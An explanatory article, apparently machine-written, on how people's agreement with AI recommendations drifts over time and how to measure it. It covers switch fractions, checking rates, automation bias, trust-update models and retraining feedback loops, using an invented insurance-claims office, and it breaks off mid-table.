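# How people's agreement with AI recommendations changes over time, and how to measure it

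## What a rising agreement rate can mean

Many organisations now show staff a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system but leave the final decision to them. A doctor may see an algorithm's reading of a scan before making a diagnosis, and a programmer may approve or reject code that an AI has written. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation; medical researchers also call it concordance. *Agreement drift* is a sustained rise or fall in that rate over months or years. Upward drift can mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking its recommendations, and organisations that rely on human review have good reason to find out which.

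In an invented example, a claims office handles 1,000 insurance claims a month. An AI recommends approving or refusing each claim, and a claims handler makes the final decision. In January the handlers agree with the AI on 900 claims, an agreement rate of 90%. In December they agree on 970, or 97%. The other decisions, 100 in January and 30 in December, are *overrides*, meaning decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation.

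### What the office would need to count

Some of those matches would have happened anyway. The *independent match rate* is the share of claims in which the handler would reach the AI's answer without seeing it. The office can measure it with a *blind first reading*, a decision that the handler records before seeing the recommendation. If nobody recorded a first decision, the office can use a comparison group instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared people who worked without AI with people who saw its advice. For each case, the share of the first group who disagreed with the AI was the largest possible shift towards its answer, and the study measured how much of that shift occurred in the second group. This method gives a group average, so it cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

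The *switch fraction* covers the claims in which the handler first disagreed with the AI, and gives the share in which the handler then changed to its answer. If nobody who starts out agreeing with the AI later moves away from it, the measures fit together in one line:

agreement rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

where *m* is the independent match rate and *s* the switch fraction. Suppose that in January *m* is 85%. Handlers start out disagreeing in 150 claims, switch in 50 of them and override in the other 100, so *s* is one third. December's 97% can now come about in very different ways. Handlers may still disagree at first in 150 claims but switch in 120 of them, which puts the switch fraction at 80%. Or the AI's answers may have moved closer to the handlers' own, so that they disagree at first in only 45 claims and still switch in a third. Both routes leave 30 overrides and draw the same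 line on the manager's chart, although handlers have become far more willing to give way only where the switch fraction rose.

The switch fraction comes from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), in which 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but the researchers told different groups different things about the model's accuracy. Before participants received any feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch fractions and under 4% of the variation in agreement. A weaker effect on agreement would be expected, since agreement also counts tasks on which the person and model matched from the start. *A Decision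 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that reliance can be defined only where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

The *checking rate* is the share of recommendations that the handler examines before accepting or rejecting them. It is probably the hardest of these measures to observe, because a log can show that a claim file was opened but not whether anyone read it. *Conditional agreement* is the agreement rate within one kind of recommendation, such as claims the AI recommends refusing.

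### How an overall rate hides a large change

Conditional agreement matters most when the AI gives one answer far more often than the other. For example, a neighbouring office might also handle 1,000 claims a month, with the AI recommending approval for nine in ten of them.

| AI's recommendation | Claims | Overrides, January | Overrides, December | Agreement, January | Agreement, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
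| Approve | 900 | 10 | 10 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Refuse | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 90% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 97% | 98% |

Overrides of the "refuse" recommendations have halved. The overall agreement rate has risen by only one percentage point, which could well be chance given the number of cases each month. If 20 of the AI's 100 refusals are wrong every month, and the January overrides caught all of them, then by December ten claimants a month are going without money the insurer owes them.

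The overall rate can also rise when handlers' behaviour hasn't changed. If the AI in this office starts to recommend refusal in 50 claims instead of 100, and handlers override each kind of recommendation as often as they did in January, the overall rate rises from 97% to about 98%. With January's mix of recommendations, a handler who approved every claim unread would match the AI in 90% of cases, so statisticians also compute agreement corrected for chance. Screening for rare conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung, also produces mostly one answer.

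### Six explanations for the same curve

The most favorable explanation for the office's rise from 90% to 97% agreement is that the AI improved. Perhaps it misread water damage claims in January, the supplier fixed the fault in spring, and handlers now have fewer errors to override. If so, the independent match rate and the share of recommendations that later prove correct would also rise.

A rise in agreement may also be welcome if the AI hasn't changed but staff have learned when it is right. For example, a claims handler may stop overruling it on broken windscreens after finding that it was usually right about them, but keep overruling it on stolen jewellery, where it is often wrong. She then overrules the AI less often, and a larger share of her overrides are justified.

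A third possibility is that staff check less. Whether that is bad depends on the error rate and the stakes. If the AI errs once in a thousand small claims and a proper check takes twenty minutes, it is reasonable to read fewer files. Checking less is a mistake when the missed errors do more harm than the saved time is worth, and the agreement rate doesn't measure that harm.

Staff may instead have lost skill. They open the file as diligently as before but no longer recognise an inflated repair estimate, because they have relied on the AI to do so for a year. The checking rate stays high, so an office that monitored only whether staff looked at the file would miss the problem. This loss of skill is unwelcome, except perhaps in an office certain that it will never need unaided judgement again.

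The agreement rate can also rise because the AI changes. If the supplier regularly retrains it on the office's final decisions, its recommendations will move closer to what the handlers tend to decide. That is useful when the decisions are sound and the handlers reached them independently. If the handlers tend to miss the same things, the AI will learn to miss them too, and the agreement rate will rise with no gain in accuracy. If many of the decisions were copied from earlier recommendations, the AI is partly learning from its own output.

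Lastly, the cases or the workforce may have changed. For example, a hailstorm might bring in hundreds of simple, near-identical claims, or the two most sceptical handlers might retire. A rise for these reasons is neither good nor bad in itself, although losing the sceptics might be serious.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and real data seldom separate them cleanly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI coding agents had submitted to public software projects. When they split each reviewer's history at its midpoint, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. They offer three explanations: reviewers learned from good experience that the code deserved approval, a growing backlog pushed them towards approving, or they began approving by reflex. The researchers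 lean towards reflex because comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. But better code also needs fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

The study's other checks narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. The rise also tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, as one would expect if it came from changes in the reviewers rather than software updates. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews.

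A cleaner separation needs comparison groups, and Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out which ones. They measure the quality of outcomes, which for the claims office could be the share of correct decisions. Imagine four groups of comparable handlers in December, with invented scores:

- handlers who have never had the AI decide 86% of claims correctly;
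- handlers who see it for the first time that month reach 92%;
- handlers who have had it all year reach 89%;
- handlers who had it all year and have just lost it reach 83%.

The *immediate effect* of the AI is the gap between first-time users and people who never had it, which here is plus 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the gap between year-long users and first-time users, which is minus 3. The two add up to the *global effect*, which is plus 3. The office still gains from the AI, but habituation has halved the benefit. The *skilling effect* is the gap between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it. Here it is minus 3, which suggests a loss of skill.

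This scheme separates habituation from outside influences, such as growing general experience, a different mix of cases or a shortage of resources, which appear as changes in the immediate effect over time. It assumes that nobody updates the AI during the study, so it cannot handle an AI that improves or learns from staff decisions. A negative habituation effect also doesn't identify its cause. Wang and Baiocchi point out that people may have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything, as clinicians do when a system gives them too many alerts. The agreement rate helps distinguish the two, because it rises when people accept every recommendation and falls when they ignore them.

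### Automation bias, complacency, overreliance and deskilling

Writers often use the following four terms loosely, but they mean different things. *Automation bias* is a tendency in judgement to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, or to accept it without checking. *Complacency* is a lack of attention, in which a person checks an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes require. *Overreliance* is the resulting behaviour of accepting wrong recommendations that the person could have caught. *Deskilling* is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with automated help.

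The tendencies overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies that predate current AI, traced complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Automation bias led to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong recommendation. For example, a claims handler makes a commission error by refusing a valid claim because the AI recommended refusal.

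Accepting a wrong recommendation isn't always overreliance, because the recommendation may have been the better bet on the information available. This is why the definition above includes the phrase "could have caught". For the same reason, Guo and colleagues object to a common test that counts every accepted error as overreliance. They ask instead how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the AI when its answer differs from the person's, and they call it overreliance only when people follow the AI more often than that. They separately measure the loss from following the AI at a sensible overall rate but in the wrong cases. To test whether staff catch the errors they could, an organisation can plant a *seeded error*, a deliberately wrong recommendation, in the normal flow of work.

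A high agreement rate is poor evidence of whether people are relying on an AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, notes that people who accept everything from a very accurate system will perform well while merely complying with it. Their good results depend on the system staying accurate. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, whose habits may differ from those of people with ten years in the job.

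### Does agreement breed agreement?

In addition to the six explanations, a high agreement rate could itself cause further increases. A handler who repeatedly sees the AI give the answer she had in mind may take each match as a sign that the AI is reliable. She then checks less, finds fewer reasons to disagree, and grows more confident with the next month's matches. An office's rate could rise this way from 90% to 97% with no change in the AI, the claims or the staff.

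The first step of that loop is plausible. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no information about a model's accuracy judge it by its agreement with their own confident judgements. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. These findings don't show whether the loop continues for months among people who do the work for a living.

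Ordinary records are poorly suited to showing whether frequent agreement itself makes people trust an AI more. An accurate AI produces frequent agreement and also earns trust, so the two rise together even if one doesn't cause the other. A better test would vary how often the person and the AI agree while keeping the AI's accuracy fixed, and would follow people long enough for habits to form. Few studies follow people for that long. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes a lack of long-term evidence, which makes it difficult to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide. Agreement rates that are already high also have little room to rise. An office at 97% can gain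 only three points, so even a large further drop in checking would barely change its rate.

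## Models of how people decide whether to check

A claims handler who stops opening files will agree with the AI more often, however good or bad its recommendations are. Suppose she checks a share *c* of the recommendations and accepts the rest unread. When she checks, she decides as she would have without the AI, so she matches it at her independent match rate *m*. When she doesn't check, she matches it every time. Her agreement rate *A* is therefore

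*A* = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − *c*(1 − *m*)

The term *c*(1 − *m*) is her override rate, because she overrides only when she checks a claim and would have decided it differently.

Suppose *m* is 90%, the AI errs in 8% of cases, and a check catches 70% of those errors.

| Share of cases checked | Agreement rate | AI errors caught, as a share of all cases | AI errors missed, as a share of all cases |
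|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.56% | 7.44% |

In an office with 1,000 claims a month, the number of errors caught falls from 56 to about 6 while the agreement rate rises by nine percentage points.

The formula is a special case of *A* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*, with the switch fraction *s* equal to 1 − *c*. An office that knows *m* can solve it for *c* to estimate the share of claims its staff check. If *m* has stayed at 85% and agreement has risen from 90% to 97%, checking has fallen from two thirds of claims to one fifth.

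That estimate assumes that the AI's recommendation doesn't influence people once they check a case, and that they choose at random which cases to check. If some people read the file and then defer to the AI anyway, they check more than the estimate implies. A handler who can tell at a glance which files are doubtful could halve her checking and still override the AI almost as often, so her agreement rate would hardly change.

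### What people learn from recommendations they did not check

To explain why *c* would fall over time, a model must describe what the handler believes about the AI. Many researchers represent this belief with a Beta distribution, which describes how likely the handler thinks each possible value of the AI's accuracy is. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which work like running counts of the AI's successes and failures. The handler's best estimate of the AI's accuracy is α/(α + β). The larger the counts, the less a new case changes the estimate.

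Deciding what counts as a success is difficult because nobody tells the handler which recommendations were right. Suppose she counts every agreement as a success and every override as a failure. This is plausible, at least for cases she has thought about, because Lu and Yin found that people without feedback judge a model by how much it agrees with them. It is a stronger assumption that she also counts the recommendations she accepted without checking as successes.

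Suppose she starts with α = 8 and β = 2, an estimate of 80% with the weight of ten past cases. She checks the next 100 claims and agrees with the AI on 90, which raises her estimate to 98/110, or 89%. When the office gets busy, she checks only 50 of the following 100 claims, agrees with the AI on 45 of those, and accepts the other 50 unread. Her estimate would stay at 89% if she counted only the claims she checked, but counting the 50 unread claims as agreements too raises it to 92%.

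If she goes on like this, her estimate of the AI's accuracy will approach the rate at which she agrees with it. The AI is right 92% of the time, but she will come to believe it is right 95% of the time if she checks half of its recommendations, and 99% if she checks one in ten.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule for checking compares the cost of a check with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, and *e* the handler's estimate of the AI's error rate. An average check then prevents a loss of *e* × *d* × *L*. She should check only while this is more than *k*, which means only while

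*e* > *k*/(*Ld*)

If a check takes $7 worth of her time, a wrong decision costs $200 and *d* is 70%, the threshold is 7/(200 × 0.7), or 5%.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described their habits in similar terms. They said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some had deliberately decided that a task did not deserve more effort. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, which the rule does not account for.

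The rule and the counting habit together produce a loop. A handler who checks everything and matches the AI in 90% of cases estimates its error rate at about 10%. That is above the 5% threshold, so she keeps checking, and the disagreements she finds the next month keep her estimate about the same. A colleague who matches it in 96% of cases estimates the error rate at 4% and stops checking. He then sees no disagreements because he no longer forms his own view. If his 4% came from four overrides in 100 claims, accepting 300 more claims unread lowers it to four in 400, or 1%, so he becomes more confident in the AI without learning anything new about its accuracy.

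The loop therefore needs a high starting match rate. Someone who checks everything disagrees with the AI in a share 1 − *m* of cases, so with a 5% threshold they stop checking only if *m* is at least 95%. A match rate that high can mean that the AI is very accurate or that the person misses its errors. In the second case, the loop starts for the person whose checking was weakest to begin with.

A lucky run of matches can lead a handler to stop checking even when her true disagreement rate is above the threshold. Suppose a new handler's true match rate is 90%, and she starts with the correct belief that she will disagree with the AI one time in ten, but gives that belief the weight of only ten cases. If she matches the AI on her first ten claims, her estimate falls to one in twenty, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so she stops checking. The chance of ten straight matches is 0.9 to the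 tenth power, about 35%. If her initial belief had the weight of 100 cases, she would need 100 straight matches, which almost never happens.

An all-or-nothing rule also makes agreement jump to 100% overnight, whereas real checking probably declines gradually. Suppose instead that the colleague estimates the AI's error rate each month from the previous month's overrides. He checks every claim when his estimate is 5% or more and proportionally fewer when it is lower, so at 4% he checks four fifths of them. His agreement rate is 96% in the first month, 96.8% in the second and 97.4% in the third. By the twelfth month he checks about 9% of claims and agrees with the AI on 99.7%. The handler who starts at 90% agreement stays at 90%. Agreement still rises only if it starts above 95%, but the rise is now gradual and looks like agreement drift.

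### What can break the loop

Someone who has stopped checking can still correct their estimate of the AI's error rate if errors surface without a check. Take the new handler who stopped after ten lucky matches, while the AI was erring in 8% of claims. If every error came back to her as a complaint, her estimate would climb towards 8% and she would start checking again. If only some came back, her estimate would climb towards only that fraction of 8%, so more than five eighths of the errors would have to surface for it to pass 5%. Errors are also unlikely to surface evenly, because a claimant who was wrongly refused may appeal, but few people report an overpayment.

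One conspicuous failure should make little difference to someone who only counts failures. The colleague with four failures in 400 cases would then have five in 401, still close to 1%. People seem to react far more strongly. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust in an automated vehicle at each intersection. Trust grew slowly while the vehicle performed well, dropped sharply once they saw that it was imperfect, and recovered as it performed reliably again. After an AI cited an article that did not exist, one interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the failure "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. A failure can evidently restart checking, but checking may well lapse again if trust recovers as it did in the driving study.

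Random checks are more dependable because they happen even when nothing has gone wrong. If the office makes the handler check one claim in twenty, chosen at random, she will disagree with the AI on about 10% of that sample. Whether she then starts checking more again depends on how she uses the result. If she treats the sample as evidence about all the claims, her estimate goes back to 10%. If she adds the sample to the claims she accepted unread, her recorded disagreement rate is only 0.5%, and she carries on as before. The office would do better to show her the results for the checked claims separately.

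A related remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulated a human operator with a network of simple connected units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduced the known effect of this remedy, the basic complacency effect, and the influence of task complexity.

### Learned carelessness

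The loop described so far depends on a mistaken belief about the AI. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a broader loop, an "integrated model" of complacency and automation bias. It starts with a person's *complacency potential*, meaning how readily they let their attention to an automated system slip. This is affected by traits such as their attitudes to technology and confidence in their own ability, and by how reliable and consistent the system has been. Workload and the person's state at the time then help determine whether their attention does slip. If it does, they may look at less of the available information, or look at it without taking it in.

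If the system is wrong during a lapse in checking, the person may miss a problem or act on a bad recommendation. Usually the system is right, and the person saves some effort without any bad result. This creates two feedback loops. In the positive loop, each lapse without a bad result makes the next one more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey relate this to *learned carelessness*, a psychological term for people growing careless when carelessness has had no bad results. In the negative loop, experiencing a failure makes people more careful again. With a reliable system, the positive loop operates on most days and the negative loop only occasionally.

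Learned carelessness can develop even in people who judge the AI's accuracy correctly. A handler could know that the AI errs in 8% of claims and still drift into skimming because skimming has never got her into trouble. Telling her the true error rate should stop the counting loop but might do little about learned carelessness. The review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and that the bias affected teams as well as individuals. The model specifies which influences matter and their direction, but not their strength, so it cannot predict how fast an agreement rate would climb or where it would settle.

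### When rare checking is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. In a 2000 passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the real fault may lie in the system's design. They reasoned that someone monitoring several things should rarely check the one that hardly ever fails. Even a person who divides attention optimally will therefore miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove carelessness.

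The claims example supports their objection more strongly than the 5% threshold suggests, because the threshold counts the errors that checking removes but not those it adds. With *m* at 90%, the handler who checks everything overrides the AI in 10% of cases, but only 5.6 of those 10 percentage points are errors she has caught. If every claim has one right answer, approve or refuse, the other 4.4 points are correct recommendations she has overturned. Wrong final decisions therefore fall from 8% when she checks nothing to 6.8% when she checks everything, a gain of 1.2 points. At $200 per wrong decision, the average check saves $2.40 and costs $7. On these figures she should stop checking, even though the AI's 8% error rate is well above the threshold.

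Under a fuller rule, she would check only while *L*(*ed* − *f*) > *k*, where *f* is the chance that a check leads her to overturn a correct recommendation. The answer changes again if the two kinds of mistake differ in cost. If her wrong overrides cost only $20 each, because in most of them she approves a small claim that the insurer could have refused, a check saves about $10 and is worth making.

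The reply to Moray and Inagaki accepts much of this, and treats a low checking rate or a missed error as evidence of complacency only when it is compared with how much checking the situation required. Researchers using AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system, make this comparison by identifying which readings a person needs to verify the machine's diagnosis.

Whether someone counts as complacent can depend on which norm the researcher chooses. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency would have made them less efficient.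 In this model, the best way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the threshold rule people should check a more reliable system less.

The threshold for checking also depends on whose losses are counted. A missed error may mean the loss of a month's rent for the claimant and a lawsuit for the insurer, but only an awkward conversation for the handler. If *L* is her own loss, her threshold is much higher than her employer's, and she can reasonably stop checking long before her employer would want her to. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has modelled a related incentive, in which a better AI gives workers less reason to make an effort.

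The threshold rule accounts for the errors a check can catch, but not for what the handler learns about the AI, which may be better or worse than it was last year. This information is useful even when she believes the error rate is 1%, and it is most useful when nobody else is checking. A reasonable norm for a very reliable system is therefore probably to check at a low rate rather than not at all.

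### Models of changing trust

Most published models of trust in automation track the system's visible performance rather than people's agreement with it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) traces them to Lee and Moray's 1992 model, which predicted an operator's trust at each moment partly from its level the moment before. Later experiments found that trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success.

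*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) built this asymmetry into a Beta distribution by letting a failure add more to β than a success adds to α. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted such weights to data and found 3.79 for a success and 4.54 for a failure. That ratio of 1.2 is too small to bring the colleague with one failure in a hundred back above his 5% threshold after a single bad case. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted a Beta model to people working with an automated threat detector for 100 trials and found three distinct patterns in how their trust changed, so an office's average could hide such differences among its staff.

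Two models from 2026 include the decision to check. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes people who see an AI's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim. They estimate the AI's reliability as a weighted average of what someone told them about it and the share of its verdicts that have proved right. This average has the same form as the mean of a Beta distribution. People are less likely to check when this estimate is higher or checking takes more effort, and more likely to check when they are more confident in their own judgement.

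Unlike in the counting loop, people in Trattner's model receive a correct explanation after every case, whether or not they checked. Their estimate of the AI's accuracy therefore moves towards the true value, and they could not believe for long that an AI with an 8% error rate errs in only 1% of cases. They still check less as they come to trust the AI, but only because it has been accurate.

Trattner assumes that people learn mainly from the checks they make, so those who check less also learn less. Each check strengthens their memory of the relevant rule by a full unit, while reading the explanation without having checked adds only a small fraction of a unit. Users may therefore learn less from an AI that is always right than from one they know to be fallible. If the handler's skill declined in this way and *d* fell from 70% to 35%, the simple threshold *k*/(*Ld*) would double from 5% to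 10%. Even the handler who matched the AI in 90% of cases would then have no reason to go on checking. Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, which can explore what it implies but cannot show that people behave this way.

Ahana Biswas's *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn whether an answer is correct only if they verify it. If they accept it unverified, they get a weaker signal that tends to be too optimistic. This assumption is milder than counting every unchecked agreement as a full success.

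In these simulations, task difficulty and AI quality set a baseline level of overreliance. Overreliance changed more when people could see how many of their colleagues accepted answers unverified, and this made doing the same more attractive. An index of overreliance, which counted each wrong answer accepted unverified as 1 and each partly right one as a half, then rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. When people only learned from colleagues' experience, their opinions moved closer together but the average opinion stayed the same.

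Ahana Biswas also derived when such an office could tip. In a simplified version of the model, the share *u* of people who accept answers unverified satisfies

*u* = σ(θ(*pu* − *g*))

where *p* is the strength of the social influence, *g* the advantage of being careful, θ how sharply people respond to differences in benefit, and σ an S-shaped function that turns its input into a share between 0 and 1. If θ*p* is greater than 4 and *g* lies within a certain range, the same office can settle into either of two stable states, one in which most people verify and one in which few do. In the full simulation θ*p* went as high as 6, but the change was gradual, because people differed from one another and their circumstances kept shifting. Making colleagues' verification visible, or weakening the social influence, reversed the decline in checking. None of this used data from real users. It does suggest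 that an office could lose its habit of checking even if no single handler's own experience would have led her to stop.

### How well the models describe real people

Comparisons with people's behaviour support some parts of these models and cast doubt on others. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 245 people to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases. They compared several ways of predicting when someone would accept the AI's advice. A cost-benefit calculation similar in spirit to the threshold rule predicted this less accurately than a *hidden Markov model*, in which a person is always at one of three unobserved levels of trust and moves between them with probabilities that depend on recent experience and the stakes. People's trust was also more stable when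 wrong answers carried a heavier penalty. Because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to feedback than about the loop that runs without it.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Shreyan Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests Beta updating directly. It reanalyses data from 240 people who each did 30 tasks with an AI. After each task, they saw whether the AI had been correct and then reported how likely it was to be correct in future. On average, the reports changed by about half as much as a Beta calculation implied. But 67.3% of them did not change at all, and the rest changed by close to the calculated amount. A report was more likely to change when the outcome differed more from what the person expected.

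If people generally learn like this, the loop should slow down over time, because one more agreement doesn't surprise someone who already trusts the AI. An unexpected failure would probably still change that person's trust. The evidence is not conclusive, because some people may have changed their minds by too little to bother reporting, and a Beta estimate also changes very little after many cases.

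The loop also implies that people's past agreement with an AI should help predict their trust in it. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 53 people looked for soldiers in images over five sessions, held two days apart. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The best version of the model explained about 70% of the variation in trust. Removing each person's initial trust from the model lowered that figure to 52%. Removing the number of recent disagreements lowered it by only 1.5 percentage points, and removing the running total of disagreements lowered it by 0.7.

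People's trust depended far more on their initial trust than on how often the AI agreed with them. This is weaker evidence against the loop than it first appears, because the measures of agreement and disagreement overlap, so removing one leaves much of its information in the others. Fer and colleagues also excluded the first session from the model because trust varied most then, but an early run of agreement would be expected to matter most in that session.

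A more basic doubt is whether checking depends on trust at all. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier research assumed it does in everyday chatbot use without testing this directly, and suggests that people may verify answers out of routine, whatever they think of the system. A handler who was trained to open every file might keep doing so even if she estimated the AI's error rate at 1%. Her agreement rate would then stay close to *m* however much her trust in it grew.

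## What happens when the AI learns from decisions it has influenced

Retraining the AI on the office's final decisions can raise a handler's independent match rate *m* even if her checking and skill stay the same. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends refusing a claim and the handler accepts, perhaps without opening the file. The office's database stores "refuse" as the correct answer. The supplier then uses that record to train the next version of the AI, to test it, or both. Training on the record teaches the new version to repeat the mistake, and a test that uses the record scores the repeated mistake as correct.

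*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this a machine learning model feedback loop. The loop exists only if the new training or test data depend on the decisions. An office could avoid the loop by drawing these data only from a random sample of claims that investigators settled without seeing the AI's recommendation or the handler's decision.

In the checking example, the AI was right on 92% of claims, and a handler who checked them all made the right final decision on 93.2%. Suppose her overrides came from fixed habits, such as refusing every claim without a receipt, and the AI is retrained once and learns those habits perfectly. On similar claims, the new AI is right 93.2% of the time, and she has almost nothing left to override. Agreement rises from 90% to nearly 100%, but 68 claims in every 1,000 are still decided wrongly, and nobody disputes them.

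If she had checked only one claim in ten, her decisions would have been right 92.1% of the time, so the new AI would have gained almost nothing from her. Retraining can also work better than this if handlers' mistakes are random, because an AI trained on thousands of decisions may average out the mistakes and become more accurate than the handlers.

### When an accuracy score is really an agreement rate

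If an office scores its AI against decisions that people made after seeing the AI's recommendations, the score is just the agreement rate. In the checking example, agreement rose from 90% to 99% as the handler went from checking every claim to checking one in ten. The supplier's chart would have shown the AI's "accuracy" rising by the same nine percentage points, while its real accuracy stayed at 92%.

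Such a score can also make the office reject a better product. Suppose the office tests its old AI against a new one on 1,000 claims. The new AI corrects 30 of the old one's 80 errors and makes no new ones, so it is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that handlers are as good at spotting the errors the new AI fixed as the ones it didn't.

| Source of the "correct" answers | Old AI's score | New AI's score |
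|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 92% | 95% |
| Handlers working without AI | 90% | 91.2% |
| Handlers who see the old AI's answers and check one in ten | 99% | 96.4% |

Both AIs score too low against the unaided handlers' answers, because those handlers make mistakes, but the better AI still scores higher. The order reverses against the assisted handlers' answers, because the new AI loses points wherever it corrects an error that those handlers accepted. Blind first readings are one source of unaided answers.

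In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this effect with two programs that label the grammar of sentences. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch, another reviewed them, and two others each corrected one program's output. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels.

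The two programs scored almost the same against the human-made labels, 82.3% and 82.1%. Each scored higher against labels that students had made by correcting its own output, 89.2% for the first program and 87.9% for the second, and each beat the other on the labels derived from its own output. This happened even though the form required reviewers to mark their approval word by word to prevent passive acceptance.

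Part of the increase may be harmless. Where the human-made and corrected labels differed, a fifth student judged them without knowing their source, and these judges preferred the human-made ones in 57% to 64% of cases. Their preference was much weaker where a reviewer had approved an answer that both programs gave, which suggests that some of those answers were acceptable alternatives. Correcting the output of automatic tools is a common way to label sentences, and Berzak and colleagues list German, French and Arabic collections that began this way.

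*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found a similar effect with large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. The study asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. The models scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen their suggestions than against labels from people who had not. People who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster, so working time would not have shown how much the suggestions influenced them. A score based on their labels does not measure how often people would choose the AI's label unprompted. The extra agreement does not necessarily mean more errors, though, because many of the quotes have more than one defensible label.

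*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which studies ways to combine AI and human labels, notes that human labels cannot correct systematic errors they themselves contain. If every handler in the office misreads the same policy clause, even their unaided labels will contain that mistake.

### Where repeated retraining settles

After several rounds, retraining could leave the office with a much better AI or a much worse one. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) worked out conditions for each outcome in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In their model, the AI's recommendations change people's decisions, and the next version trains on those decisions.

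Every case in the model has a true best answer, but establishing it costs too much, so the firm trains the AI to match people's decisions instead. *Utility* measures how close an answer comes to the best one. The firm cannot observe it. The *collaborative characteristic function* gives the average utility of people's final decisions when they work with an AI whose own utility is *u*:

Δ(*u*) = *u* + δ

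Here δ is the amount people add to the AI's utility, or subtract if δ is negative. δ can differ from one AI to the next. The researchers assume that each new version reproduces the previous round's decisions perfectly, so it starts with a utility of Δ(*u*). A *stable point* is a level at which utility stays the same in every later round, which requires δ to be practically zero.

If people never make the AI's answers worse, utility can only rise or stay level from one version to the next. Utility has an upper limit, and the model ignores differences too small for the firm to care about, so the process must eventually stop at a stable point. By the same reasoning, if people never improve on the AI's answers, utility falls or stays level until it reaches a stable point. If people improve on some versions and worsen others, there may be several stable points, and which one the firm reaches depends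 on where it started.

In an invented example, utility is the share of claims decided correctly. Handlers correct a good AI's obvious mistakes, but a poor AI misleads them.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of final decisions |
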